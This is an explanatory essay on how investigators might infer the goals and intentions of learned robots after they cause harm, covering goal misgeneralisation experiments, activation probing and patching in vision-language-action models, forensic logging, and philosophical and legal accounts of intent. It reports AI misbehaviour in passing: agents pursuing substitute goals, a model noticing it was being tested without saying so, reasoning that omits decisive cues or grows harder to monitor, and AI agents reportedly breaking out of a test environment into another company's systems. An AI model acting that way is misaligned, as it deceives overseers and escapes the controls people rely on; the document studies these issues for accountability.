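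The comparison with courts is limited because a court that infers purpose from a person's conduct assumes that the person has purposes, and whether a robot has any in that sense is disputed. Judson and colleagues leave that dispute aside. They describe current decision-making programs as "fancy toasters" that stand in for someone answerable, and treat the company or person who controls the program as the natural party to hold responsible. On this view, a finding that a car sought collisions would count against whoever released it.

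How much the results of such tests should count is unsettled. The crash-seeking car's designers chose to reward collisions, so the car's behaviour matches their aim. But a company could also release a car that behaves the same way because of a software fault, while the company's documents show that it wanted a safe car. Judson and colleagues raise this conflict between the program's apparent intent and the company's documented intent, and leave it to law and policy to resolve.

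## Reading the goal of a learned robot from its internals and its own explanations

A robot that runs on a neural network may have no line of code or log field that records its goal. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction, such as "put the soup in the basket", into robot movements. Its behaviour depends on its weights, hundreds of millions or billions of numbers that training has adjusted and nobody has labelled. An investigator who opens the software finds the weights and a much shorter program that combines them with the camera images.

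The training objective may not specify the goal either. Two recent VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, learn from example movements. The training software mixes an example with random noise, and the network learns to predict the correction that leads from the noise to the movement. The training score measures only the error in that prediction, so it has no term for soup, baskets or people. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) note in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* that neither model has a dedicated part for connecting words with objects. Any such connection forms implicitly in the weights.

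Suppose the arm strikes someone while carrying the soup. A log can store the active instruction, but the instruction doesn't show whether the network was steering the arm towards the basket or towards the spot where the basket usually stood. Only the second would explain why the arm swung towards an empty part of the table where someone was leaning.

### Agents that learned a different goal from the one rewarded

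Networks do learn such substitutes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent in an unfamiliar situation keeps its skills but pursues something other than what its reward function rewarded. This can happen even when the reward function is correct.

In the best-known experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent played CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, and it was worth 10. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then placed it randomly, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the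 same points in training, so the reward did not favor learning one goal over the other. Three more experiments followed the same design.

| Game | What earned the reward | What coincided with it in training | What the agent did when the two came apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching a coin | The coin was at the right-hand end | Ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Reaching the cheese | The cheese was in the top right corner | Went to the top right corner |
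| Maze with a line | Reaching a yellow line | The only line was also the only yellow object | Chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests, which uses up keys | Keys were scarce, so every key was useful | Collected all the keys, though half of them were useless |

This is the experimental unidentifiability that Amin and Singh described, with the training process in place of the investigator. An accident investigator can look for such coincidences in the training data. If the workers in a warehouse robot's training always stood on marked walkways, the robot may have learned to avoid the walkways rather than people. It could then hit a worker elsewhere on the floor, even though its reward function heavily penalized hitting anyone.

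More varied training helps, but the amount needed differs from task to task. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. The cheese agent, by contrast, kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region during training.

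Investigators also have to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. Langosco and colleagues tried a statistical test in a small grid world, comparing how well an agent's path fit heading for some square with how well it fit following a rule with no goal. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and about 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point changed. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

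Later work has made misgeneralisation somewhat more predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, then trained most of them on a second shape. They offered every agent 276 pairs of objects, most of them combinations it had never met, in 100 mazes per pair. For each agent, they gave every object a score, so that the gap between two scores predicted which object the agent would go for. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining quarter 89.7 percent of the time. The agents' behaviour outside training was therefore mostly consistent, although nothing in their training required it to be.

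After training on the second object, the agents were still somewhat attracted to features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, such as a colour, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature, so reversing the order of training could change the result a lot. Someone who examined only the last reward function could therefore miss the stage in which a robot learned its goal. General rules about which feature an agent will follow are less useful, because shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes, but the agent that chose the yellow gem had followed colour.

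Another approach is to change what training optimises. *Domain randomisation*, a standard method, varies the training situations and rewards good average performance, so a few levels with a misplaced coin barely affect the score. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines training that instead focuses on the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. In simulated grid worlds, such methods were more robust to misgeneralisation, although they did not always reach the policy they were designed to find.

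### Reading a goal from a network's activity

When a network processes an image, each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*, which change from moment to moment while the weights stay the same. An investigator can try to read a goal from the activations with a *probe*, a small formula fitted to predict some fact from them. For a warehouse robot, the investigator would record activations on many trips with known destinations, then fit a formula that separates trips to shelf 4 from trips to shelf 6. If the formula also works on trips it was not fitted to, the activations contain information about the destination. The investigator can then apply the probe to the activations from the accident.

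In an *intervention*, the investigator changes the network's activations and checks whether the robot's behaviour changes. One kind of intervention is *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of the network into another. Suppose the investigator copies activations from a trip to shelf 6 into a run where the robot is heading for shelf 4. If the robot then turns towards shelf 6, those activations influence where it goes.

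The CoinRun agent was trained with two components, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated future reward. The critic provided something like a ready-made probe of the agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The coin made no discernible difference, but the estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. They peaked where the agent was touching the end wall, so anyone relying on the critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall.

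Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. An agent trying to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back to it, but this one passed through and kept going right in all 114 cases in which it got that far. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to go right, but neither had learned to get the coin. Although the critic's goal was easy to read, the actor chose the moves.

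### Putting one task's activity into another

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) asked whether a VLA acts on the object in front of it or repeats a movement towards a remembered place. One model could put a can of soup in a basket on command, but when they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the model dropped the soup on the floor.

Their main experiment used activation patching. They recorded a model's activations while it successfully carried out one task, then injected them at every time step while the same model was given a different scene and instruction. If the activations represented a goal such as "pick up the cup", the robot should have looked for the cup in the new scene, but if they represented a path to a location, it should have repeated the old path. In simulation, π0.5 followed the old path in 99.6 percent of 1,968 episodes. The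 effect was much weaker in GR00T N1.5 (57.0 percent) and SmolVLA (52.1 percent).

Grant and colleagues repeated the test on a real industrial arm, the UR10e. Injection made the arm switch from the instructed task to the injected one in all 26 trials in one orientation and 18 of 26 in another. It never switched without injection or when they altered the activations in a random direction. When they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during the recording, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 trials. There it picked up the wrong block if there was one and otherwise closed on empty air. If a worker's hand had been there, the arm would presumably have closed on it, and a witness might have thought the robot was reaching for the hand.

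The injection replaced the activity at all 50 positions from which the model generates its movements, at two layers and at every moment. This came close to playing back a recording, so the return of the old movement is not very surprising. The result shows that this late activity encodes places, but an earlier part of the network could still represent the basket as a basket. The "remembered place" reading is more convincing given how badly these models do without any injection. Grant and colleagues cite tests in which small shifts in the position of objects reduced the success rate of two well-known VLAs to zero and that of π0.5 to 38 percent at best.

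Finer interventions are possible too. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) found patterns of activity linked to ideas such as speed and direction, and used such patterns to change how VLAs moved, including one on a physical arm. That could help explain why a robot hit someone so hard, but speed is a feature of a movement, not its goal.

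### Why a readable goal may not have driven the act

Probes could easily read the instruction from the activations of all five VLAs that Grant and colleagues tested. Yet in four of the five, the instruction affected behavior less than the camera images did whenever the scene made the task clear. OpenVLA-OFT completed 99.2 percent of one set of tasks with the proper instruction and 96 percent with none. On another set, where the scene made the task less clear, removing the instruction cut its success from 98.8 to 12 percent. A probe on the first set could correctly decode "put the soup in the basket" even though the robot's movement hardly depended on those words.

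Wulff and Cangelosi found something similar when they altered the instructions at moments sampled from recorded demonstrations. Swapping "left" and "right" or deleting the instruction strongly affected the movements that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 generated, while naming an object that was not in the scene had comparatively little effect. They caution that the test shows whether and where the words influence the movement, not whether the model interprets them correctly.

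An investigator who reads "shelf 4" from the activations at the moment of a collision therefore has to test that reading on the same moment, by replacing the activity that encodes shelf 4 with the activity for shelf 6 and leaving everything else unchanged. If the robot turns, the destination was influencing its route, unless an equally large random change also makes it turn. In that case the result means little, because almost any disturbance would have done the same. If the robot doesn't turn, the activity the investigator replaced may not have been affecting the route, though the network may also carry the destination along a second pathway that the investigator missed.

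Even a clear result would show only that the robot was going to shelf 4, which may not have been in dispute. Whether hitting the worker was a side effect or an accident depends on whether the network had detected the worker, and testing that requires a separate probe and intervention.

The choice of method can also affect the result. Patching every layer of a large network takes a long time, so researchers often use a quicker estimate called attribution patching. Wulff and Cangelosi found that the estimate closely matched the full method for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5. An expert witness who used only the estimate could point to the wrong part of the network.

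A probe also finds only what someone thought to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended tool for language models. One network turns an activation into a written description, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. In an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but had not mentioned it. Training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings by independent methods. A similar tool for robots could suggest goals that an investigator would not have guessed but could then test with interventions.

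### What a robot's written reasons are worth

Some robots and driving systems use a language model that writes out a plan or a reason in words. The words and the movement are both outputs of the system, and the words may have had little influence on the movement. Suppose a delivery robot writes "vehicle ahead, reversing" and backs into someone. An investigator can test that reason with a counterfactual query, which removes the vehicle from the stored image. If the robot still reverses, the vehicle was not the reason, or at least not the only one. If the robot writes its reason before it moves, the investigator can also edit the text and see whether the movement changes.

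The reasons a model gives for its answer can mislead by omission, since they may all be accurate and still leave out the decisive factor. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, cite evaluations, some by the models' developers, in which language models often did not mention the cues that had shaped their answers.

Gruber and Hilgert's own study examines OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant in which a language model receives messages through apps such as Telegram, stores facts about its user, and sends emails or runs commands on a computer. OpenClaw has no motors, but a household robot that takes spoken requests and keeps a memory would raise many of the same questions. Gruber and Hilgert installed it on a test machine, carried out a series of actions, and saved a copy of the disk at each stage. Comparing successive copies showed them which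 files each action had changed.

The most useful file was the session transcript, which records messages, the assistant's actions and their results, and whatever reasoning the model's provider releases. An investigator can trace an action back through the transcript to one of four origins.

| Origin of the action | Where OpenClaw records it | What can mislead an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| A user's request | Messages marked as coming from the user | When the assistant delegates work to a helper program, its own orders to the helper carry the same mark |
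| Stored memory | Text files, and transcript entries for the assistant's changes to them | A person can edit the files directly, which leaves no entry in the transcript |
| A schedule | A list of jobs and a log of each run | A job may run in a separate session with its own transcript |
| The assistant's own earlier reasoning | Reasoning passages in the transcript | The provider may release only a summary |

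Gruber and Hilgert then classify the action as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, started by the assistant itself, or indeterminate. If a household robot spilled boiling water on someone, attention would turn to whoever requested the action or, if a schedule triggered it, to whoever set up the schedule, possibly months earlier.

The transcript has gaps. OpenClaw doesn't keep the model's full input for each decision, so an investigator has to reconstruct it from files that may have changed since. It also deletes its general activity logs after 24 hours. The providers of leading models, including Claude and Gemini, release summaries of the reasoning and an encrypted version of it, though Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from one Gemini model comprehensive and helpful.

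Running the assistant again does not fill these gaps reliably. When Gruber and Hilgert asked it for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of regular tasks. They trace such differences to random choices in the model, small changes in the text it receives, and replies from outside services. A different result on a rerun therefore doesn't prove that the record is false.

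Sometimes investigators cannot run the model at all. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that outside investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning but could not question the main model involved. They therefore could not check its stated reasons by changing a fact and seeing whether it acted differently.

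Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind it by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic is also concerned that more of a model's thinking may take place without appearing in its written reasoning. Lindsey's team has moved from trying to explain networks completely to work that can improve safety soon, including investigations of what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved. These findings concern language models, but many robots now use such models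 as components.

### What to save at the moment of harm

Insurers may create demand for this kind of analysis. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim involving an AI agent. Such a report can examine the goal of a robot with a learned policy only if someone has kept the right data.

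The investigator first needs the robot's **weights**, because no one can probe or rerun the model without them. They must be the version the robot was running when it caused the harm, so the investigator should ask for them before an update replaces them.

The **inputs** are everything the network received: the camera images at the resolution it used, the instruction, the joint positions, and any memory of earlier events.

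The **random numbers** matter because models such as π0.5 and GR00T start each movement from random noise and refine it step by step, so the same image and instruction can produce different movements. A *random seed*, the starting value from which software generates this noise, reproduces it only if the software and the number of earlier draws are the same. Saving the noise itself is safer and takes little space. If a model plans 50 small movements at a time and each consists of seven numbers, the noise for one plan is 350 numbers. Without the noise, investigators can rerun the model to see how often the arm swings out, but they cannot reconstruct what happened inside the network that day.

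The **activations** take up the most storage. A network with 32 layers, 1,000 positions per layer and 2,000 numbers per position produces 64 million numbers each time it runs. At two bytes each, that is 128 megabytes, or about 1.3 gigabytes a second for a robot that decides ten times a second. Most robots could not store that much for long, but they may not need to, because the investigator can recompute the activations from the weights, inputs and noise. Different chips can give slightly different results, so the investigator should check that the recomputed motor commands match the logged ones. As a further check, a robot could store the activations from a few layers for the seconds around a collision.

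The maker should also preserve the training history, including the example movements, the reward functions and the order of the stages. An investigator needs this history to look for coincidences like the coin at the end of the level, and Brown and Young's results suggest that the early stages can matter as much as the last. The images and noise are more urgent to save, because a recorder with limited storage soon writes over them. The robot has to lock that part of its memory automatically when it registers a collision. If it fails to register the collision, a person will need to lock the memory.

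## Whether a robot can intend the harm it causes

Suppose the investigators saved everything they needed. A shop robot had to put a box on a shelf, and a worker called Ana was standing in the way. The robot pushed her aside with its arm and put the box down. Ana fell and broke her wrist. After testing the program, the investigators are confident that it makes the robot push people in this situation, although the robot could wait for them to move.

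Knowing that the robot's policy favoured the outcome does not establish that the robot intended it. A heavy door with a strong spring tends to hit slow walkers, but nobody thinks it intends to. A high intention-quotient would be further evidence that the policy favoured the outcome, but it would not establish intent either.

People use the word "intention" in several ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone can intend to finish an article by the end of the month, type with the intention of finishing it, or type a particular word intentionally. An accident investigation is mostly about the second use, the intention with which the robot acted, meaning what the push was for.

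### What three philosophers would add

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. The robot extended its arm to move Ana, moved her to clear the way to the shelf, and cleared the way to put down the box. Each purpose answers a "Why?" about the step before it. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, an encyclopedia article on Anscombe, notes that these answers run in the opposite order to the agent's reasoning, which starts from the end and works towards the means. If a robot has an explicit planner, an investigator can look for that reasoning in the log. Breaking Ana's wrist has no place in that reasoning, because it did nothing to get the box onto the shelf.

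The push was a means to the robot's goal. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, quotes Anscombe's remark that it is "nonsense to pretend" that people do not intend the means they take to their ends. So if the robot acted for reasons at all, it intended to push Ana, even though its only goal was the shelf. For Anscombe, too, whether an act is intended depends on how it is described, as it did when the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner. If the program had classified Ana as a cardboard display, the robot would have intended to move a display but not to push a person.

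Anscombe's account is hard to apply to a robot because the question "Why?" is addressed to the agent, who knows what they are doing without watching themselves. Similarly, a robot's program holds the motor command before any sensor confirms the movement, but it is doubtful that a stored command amounts to knowledge.

Michael Bratman, an American philosopher, treats intention as commitment to a plan. Wanting something is not enough, because people want many things they never settle on doing. Someone who has settled on an end looks for means to it, rules out options that conflict with it, and does not keep reopening the question. An investigator can test whether the robot behaves this way. If Ana steps back in front of the shelf and the robot pushes her again or finds another way to move her, it was trying to clear its path. If she had fallen without injury, the robot presumably would not have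 tried again to hurt her, so the injury was not part of the plan. The investigator should also check that the program stores a plan, because a policy that chooses each action from the current camera image alone might push Ana twice simply because it registered the same scene twice.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, tested this kind of persistence in a software agent. They asked it to build a web server with a login system and caused failures along the way, for example by removing components it needed or corrupting its settings. In fifty trials the agent never switched to a different objective, even when it gave up, and it rarely repeated a command that had failed. It succeeded more often when all four kinds of failure occurred at once than in the mildest trials, apparently because it abandoned its original approach and tried another. An agent that keeps its objective and changes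 its methods fits Bratman's account well, but a single programming task is narrow evidence, and the experimenters had chosen the objective.

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance requires much less. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online essay, quotes his procedure, which is to treat the object as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on them. The shop robot ought to believe that Ana is blocking the shelf and want to put the box there, so you predict that it will push her. Lancaster University's course page *The Intentional Stance* says the only test is whether such predictions succeed and are the most efficient ones available.

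The robot probably passes that test, but Dennett is also willing to take the stance towards a thermostat. Bennett proposes a stricter "unity condition" in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. Describing it as seeking food shows what all this behaviour has in common, which a purely mechanical description would not. A robot whose arm shoots out whenever something blocks its front sensor is more like the thermostat. If the robot instead sometimes pushes, sometimes sounds a horn and sometimes drives round to the other side, the case for saying that it is trying to reach the shelf is much better.

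### Intention as a calculation

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines acting for an end precisely enough to compute. An agent assigns probabilities to the ways things could turn out and gives each outcome a *utility*, a number for how good that outcome is from the agent's point of view. It then chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Roughly, the agent intends to affect something if it would not have taken the action had the action made no difference to that thing.

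Let *a* be the action, *a′* an alternative from a chosen reference set, and O the features of the world in question. EU(*a*) is the expected utility of *a*. The agent intends to affect O by doing *a* if there is a set of features O′, containing O, such that for the best alternative *a′*

EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with O′ set to the values *a* would give it),

and no smaller part of O′ satisfies the inequality. In words, suppose the agent could have the action's effects on these features for free. If some alternative would then be at least as good as acting, those effects were the agent's reason to act. The condition about smaller parts removes any effect that the agent had no need of. The set O′ may be larger than O because an agent can have two reasons, each of which would be enough. A bomber who wants two people dead might go ahead even if one of them were certain to die anyway, so the calculation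 has to grant both deaths at once.

Suppose shelving the box is worth 10 points to the shop robot, the effort of pushing −1, and an injury to Ana −2. Pushing Ana is certain to move and injure her, so it is worth 7 points. Not pushing is normally worth 0.

| What the robot gets without pushing | Value of not pushing | At least 7? |
|---|---|---|
| The box on the shelf | 10 | Yes |
| Ana out of the way, so that it can shelve the box | 10 | Yes |
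| Ana's wrist broken | −2 | No |

The robot therefore intended to shelve the box and to move Ana, but not to break her wrist, although it had predicted the injury.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define what it means to intend a particular result. An agent intends to bring about a result if it intends to affect the relevant feature, considers the result possible, and expects no more utility from any other result it considers possible. A surgeon who operates on a cancer patient intends to affect whether the patient lives. If the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death, because survival was the better result.

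Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, revised this definition. They consider the agent's policy, π, and the different *settings* in which it might operate, where a setting fixes everything that is up to chance. An agent intentionally causes O in a setting *e* if there are features Y, including O, and settings W, including *e*, such that for some alternative policy π̂

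E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y set in W to the values π would give it],

and no smaller choice of Y or W will do. (U is the agent's total utility and E its expected value. Strictly, each feature in Y can have its own W.) In words, the agent gets the effects for free only in the settings where they contributed to its reason for acting.

Because of the settings, a lucky outcome no longer counts as intended. If Ana happened to be stepping aside just as the arm moved, the robot did not intentionally clear its path. Ward and colleagues show that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's second definition can get such cases wrong. In their example, a program recommends videos and is rewarded whenever the user watches. Occasionally the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the program, though the program cannot cause this. Under the older definition, the program intends that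 lucky result and not the ordinary viewing it works to produce.

### Side effects

Both definitions exclude side effects, even those the agent is certain will happen. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have lit the fire if the car would have been destroyed anyway. Lawyers call this narrow sense *direct intent*. Ward and colleagues took their requirements from a list by Hal Ashton, which also includes *indirect intent*. By that standard, someone who bombs an airliner to collect insurance on the plane indirectly intends to murder the people on board. Neither formal definition would count those deaths as intended.

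Whether an injury was intended can depend on which definition is used when the analyst describes the results coarsely. Suppose pushing injures Ana only half the time, and the analyst uses one feature, "what happened to Ana", with the values "still in the way", "moved unhurt" and "moved and hurt". By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the robot intended only "moved unhurt", because that was the best result. By Ward and colleagues' definition, it also intentionally caused "moved and hurt" whenever that happened. Pushing is now worth 8 points on average. Not pushing would be worth 9 if the robot got both results without pushing, but only 5 if it got just "moved unhurt", so both results were part of its reason to push. If the analyst records movement and injury separately, the injury is not intended under either definition.

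Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed a similar problem in a thought experiment where someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop, where it will hit one man and stop before it reaches five others. If the model has separate features for the hit and the death, the person intends to hit the man but not to kill him. If the model includes only the death, the person intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider the second model suitable for someone who cannot imagine the man surviving the hit. For the shop robot, the analyst should find out whether the program represents moving a person separately from hurting one. Otherwise the analyst's choice of features could determine what the robot "intended".

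A learned network may have no readable probabilities or utilities to put into these formulas. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version, in which the investigator guarantees the outcome and sees whether the policy changes. In the shop, the investigator would clear the space in front of the shelf before the robot arrives. If the robot stops making the pushing movement, that is evidence that it had intended to move Ana. If the arm still sweeps through the empty space, like Grant and colleagues' industrial arm, which returned to a remembered place, moving her was probably not the reason for the movement.

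The behavioural version is guaranteed to agree with the original only if the agent responds optimally to every such change and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. Real systems can change their behaviour for other reasons. GPT-4, a language model, translated French instructions for making an explosive when a user asked it to, but refused when the user named the explosive and said they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended the user to learn how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may have changed what the model recognised in the text, or how it balanced being helpful against avoiding harm.

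### Four grades of fault

Criminal law in the United States considers more than whether a result was intended. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for legislators, defines four grades of fault. It has influenced the law on this point in twenty-five states, according to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022). The table applies each grade to a result such as Ana's injury.

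| Grade | What the Code requires of a person | Counterpart evidence about a robot | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A "conscious object" to cause the result | It stops when the result is already guaranteed, and tries other means when one fails | Consciousness of the aim |
| Knowledge | Awareness that the result is "practically certain" | The planner used an estimate close to 100 percent | Awareness, as opposed to a stored number |
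| Recklessness | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, a gross deviation from law-abiding conduct | The planner had an estimate of a substantial risk and gave it little or no weight | Conscious disregard, and a grasp of what could justify the risk |
| Negligence | Failure to perceive such a risk, a gross deviation from a reasonable person's care | Its sensors had picked up the danger, and a comparable robot would have predicted the injury | A duty of care, and an agreed standard for a reasonable robot |

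Under the Code, "intentionally" means "purposely", so breaking Ana's wrist was not intentional. But if the planner had estimated the chance of injury at 97 percent, the evidence would match knowledge. If it had estimated the chance at 30 percent and the robot had pushed anyway, the evidence would match recklessness, unless something justified the risk. When a law does not specify a grade of fault, recklessness is enough under the Code. So for many offences, a prosecutor of a human defendant would not need to prove that the injury was an end or a means.

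The push itself fits the definition of purpose better. The robot pushes people only when they block the shelf, but under the Code a conditional purpose still counts as purpose unless the condition removes the harm the law is meant to prevent.

The definition of every grade except negligence includes consciousness or awareness. Negligence concerns what someone should have noticed, and because "should" implies a duty, it may be harder for a robot to meet than it seems. The people who chose the robot's sensors and let it work among staff clearly have such duties, and the same evidence could show that they were negligent. The Code uses "person" to cover human beings and, where relevant, corporations and other associations. Whether the law could convict a machine, and whether intention would be enough to make one blameworthy, are separate questions.

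### Whether the law should look for the robot's intention

The Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin would avoid searching for a machine's intention. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they fear that people could escape liability by using machines if liability depends on intention and machines have none. The law already has two ways of dealing with people whose thoughts can't be observed and organisations that lack a single mind. Courts can ascribe an intention. In the law of intentional injuries, for example, they treat people who knew that harm was substantially certain as if they had wanted it. Courts can also apply an objective standard such as reasonable care, whatever the person was thinking.

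Ayres and Balkin recommend that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They also recommend that where a human actor would be liable only for acting with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the people who design, maintain and use the program should be held to a standard of reasonable care. Their detailed examples are defamation and copyright, but the argument is easy to apply to the shop. Ana's employer should not owe her less care just because it gave the job to a robot instead of a person.

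They argue that the law considers people's state of mind mainly to protect liberty. If careless speech could be a crime, for instance, people would censor themselves. Programs have no liberty to lose and do not censor themselves out of fear, so an objective standard is not unfair to them.

That argument is flawed because the liability would fall on people, who do have liberty to lose. Ayres and Balkin themselves insist that human beings are always the real parties behind a program. If their rule applied to serious crimes, an engineer who had designed the robot carelessly could be convicted of an offence that normally requires purpose. This objection is much weaker when Ana only wants compensation, since negligence is already enough for that.

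Gervais and Nay object to the description "without intentions". They argue that legal intent has never been a description of anyone's actual mental state. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a court enforced a written agreement to sell a farm although the seller insisted he had been joking. Courts convict companies by combining what several employees knew, or by attributing one employee's state of mind to the company. The philosopher John Searle held that a computer's states have only the meaning that people give them. Gervais and Nay reply that the law has never required an intention to have meaning independent of what people give it. They would ask whether treating a system's conduct as intentional serves the purpose of the legal rule, and would then hold people responsible for that conduct. In practice, this is close to Ayres and Balkin's first strategy.

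The comparison with companies is weaker than it seems, because when a court attributes an employee's state of mind to a company, a human being had that state of mind. Perhaps nobody at the shop or the manufacturer ever thought about pushing Ana. If so, a court would have no human intention to attribute to the robot.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose to measure how far a system functions like an intentional agent. An evaluator would give it between 0 and 4 points for each of five properties: purpose (P), foresight (F), volition (V), temporal commitment (T) and coherence (C). Volition means starting actions without a prompt, and temporal commitment means sticking to a plan through delays and interruptions. The score is the average:

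FIT score = (P + F + V + T + C) / 5.

A score below 1.0 is level 0. Level 1 begins at 1.0, level 2 at 2.0, level 3 at 3.0 and level 4 at 3.6. If the shop robot got 3 for purpose, 2 for foresight, 2 for volition, 3 for temporal commitment and 3 for coherence, its score would be 2.6, which is level 2. The levels are meant to guide oversight, and designers could lower a system's level by limiting its memory or how far ahead it plans. Chiappetta and Mahari say they have not validated the measure. No one yet knows whether different evaluators would give similar scores, and a system might behave differently under evaluation than in use.

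Even a validated score would describe the robot in general, not what it was doing when it pushed Ana. A level 4 robot can still knock someone over by accident. Averaging also hides differences that matter for fault. A robot that scored 0 for foresight and full marks for the other four properties would average 3.2 and reach level 3, although it could not have predicted that anyone would get hurt. Chiappetta and Mahari do advise designers to look at the five properties separately, which makes the scheme more useful for deciding how closely to supervise a robot than for judging what it did.

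Hilbert accepts that machines have goals, which their objective functions encode, but reserves "intention" for the human act of choosing an objective function and endorsing it. Hilbert traces these human choices through five layers: the objective, the training, the deployment, each use of the system, and the continuing duty to notice and correct harm. The Model Penal Code's grades of culpability then apply to the people at each layer, according to how specific their intentions were. For example, someone who makes a die with only one face knows what it will show, while someone who makes a fair six-sided die has chosen only the odds. In Hilbert's view, the system's goals would stop tracing back to human intentions only if it replaced its own objective with one not derived from any human input, and no existing system can do that.

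Human choices can explain how a robot got its goal even if nobody chose that goal. Nobody asked the CoinRun agent to run right instead of getting the coin. Ward and colleagues point out that it kept running even when the coin was directly in front of it, so by their test it never intended to get the coin. Hilbert replies that such behaviour still results from human choices, and that people who give a machine a goal become more responsible if it pursues that goal in unexpected ways. Hilbert may be right about people's responsibility, but the CoinRun agent was not pursuing the goal they had given it.

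Hilbert also compares building an AI system to raising a child. Parents shape a child's character through thousands of decisions, and the law sometimes holds them responsible for what the child does. But a child who shoves a classmate out of the way still intends the shove, so being shaped by other people does not rule out intent. If the shop robot did not intend to push Ana, it must be because it lacks something the child has, such as awareness of what it is doing.

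## The argument that nobody is responsible for what a learning robot does

If the shop robot could not intend to push Ana, she may want a person to answer for her broken wrist. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that with machines that learn, there may be no such person. Matthias named this problem a *responsibility gap*, meaning a harm for which it seems that someone should be responsible although no one meets the conditions for responsibility.

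### Matthias's argument, premise by premise

People usually divide responsibility for a machine between its maker and its user. Someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. Matthias thinks this division works only as long as somebody can tell the user what the machine will do.

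1. To be responsible for a harm, a person must have had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose freely between alternatives in the light of them.
2. The maker of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do once experience has changed its program.
3. The user cannot predict this either, and often cannot supervise the machine, because it reacts too fast or has information that the user lacks.
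4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
5. So there is a growing class of machine actions for which nobody is responsible.

In one of Matthias's cases, the elevators in an office tower learn from the building's traffic how to keep waiting times short. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. In another, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power, and it runs into a small child.

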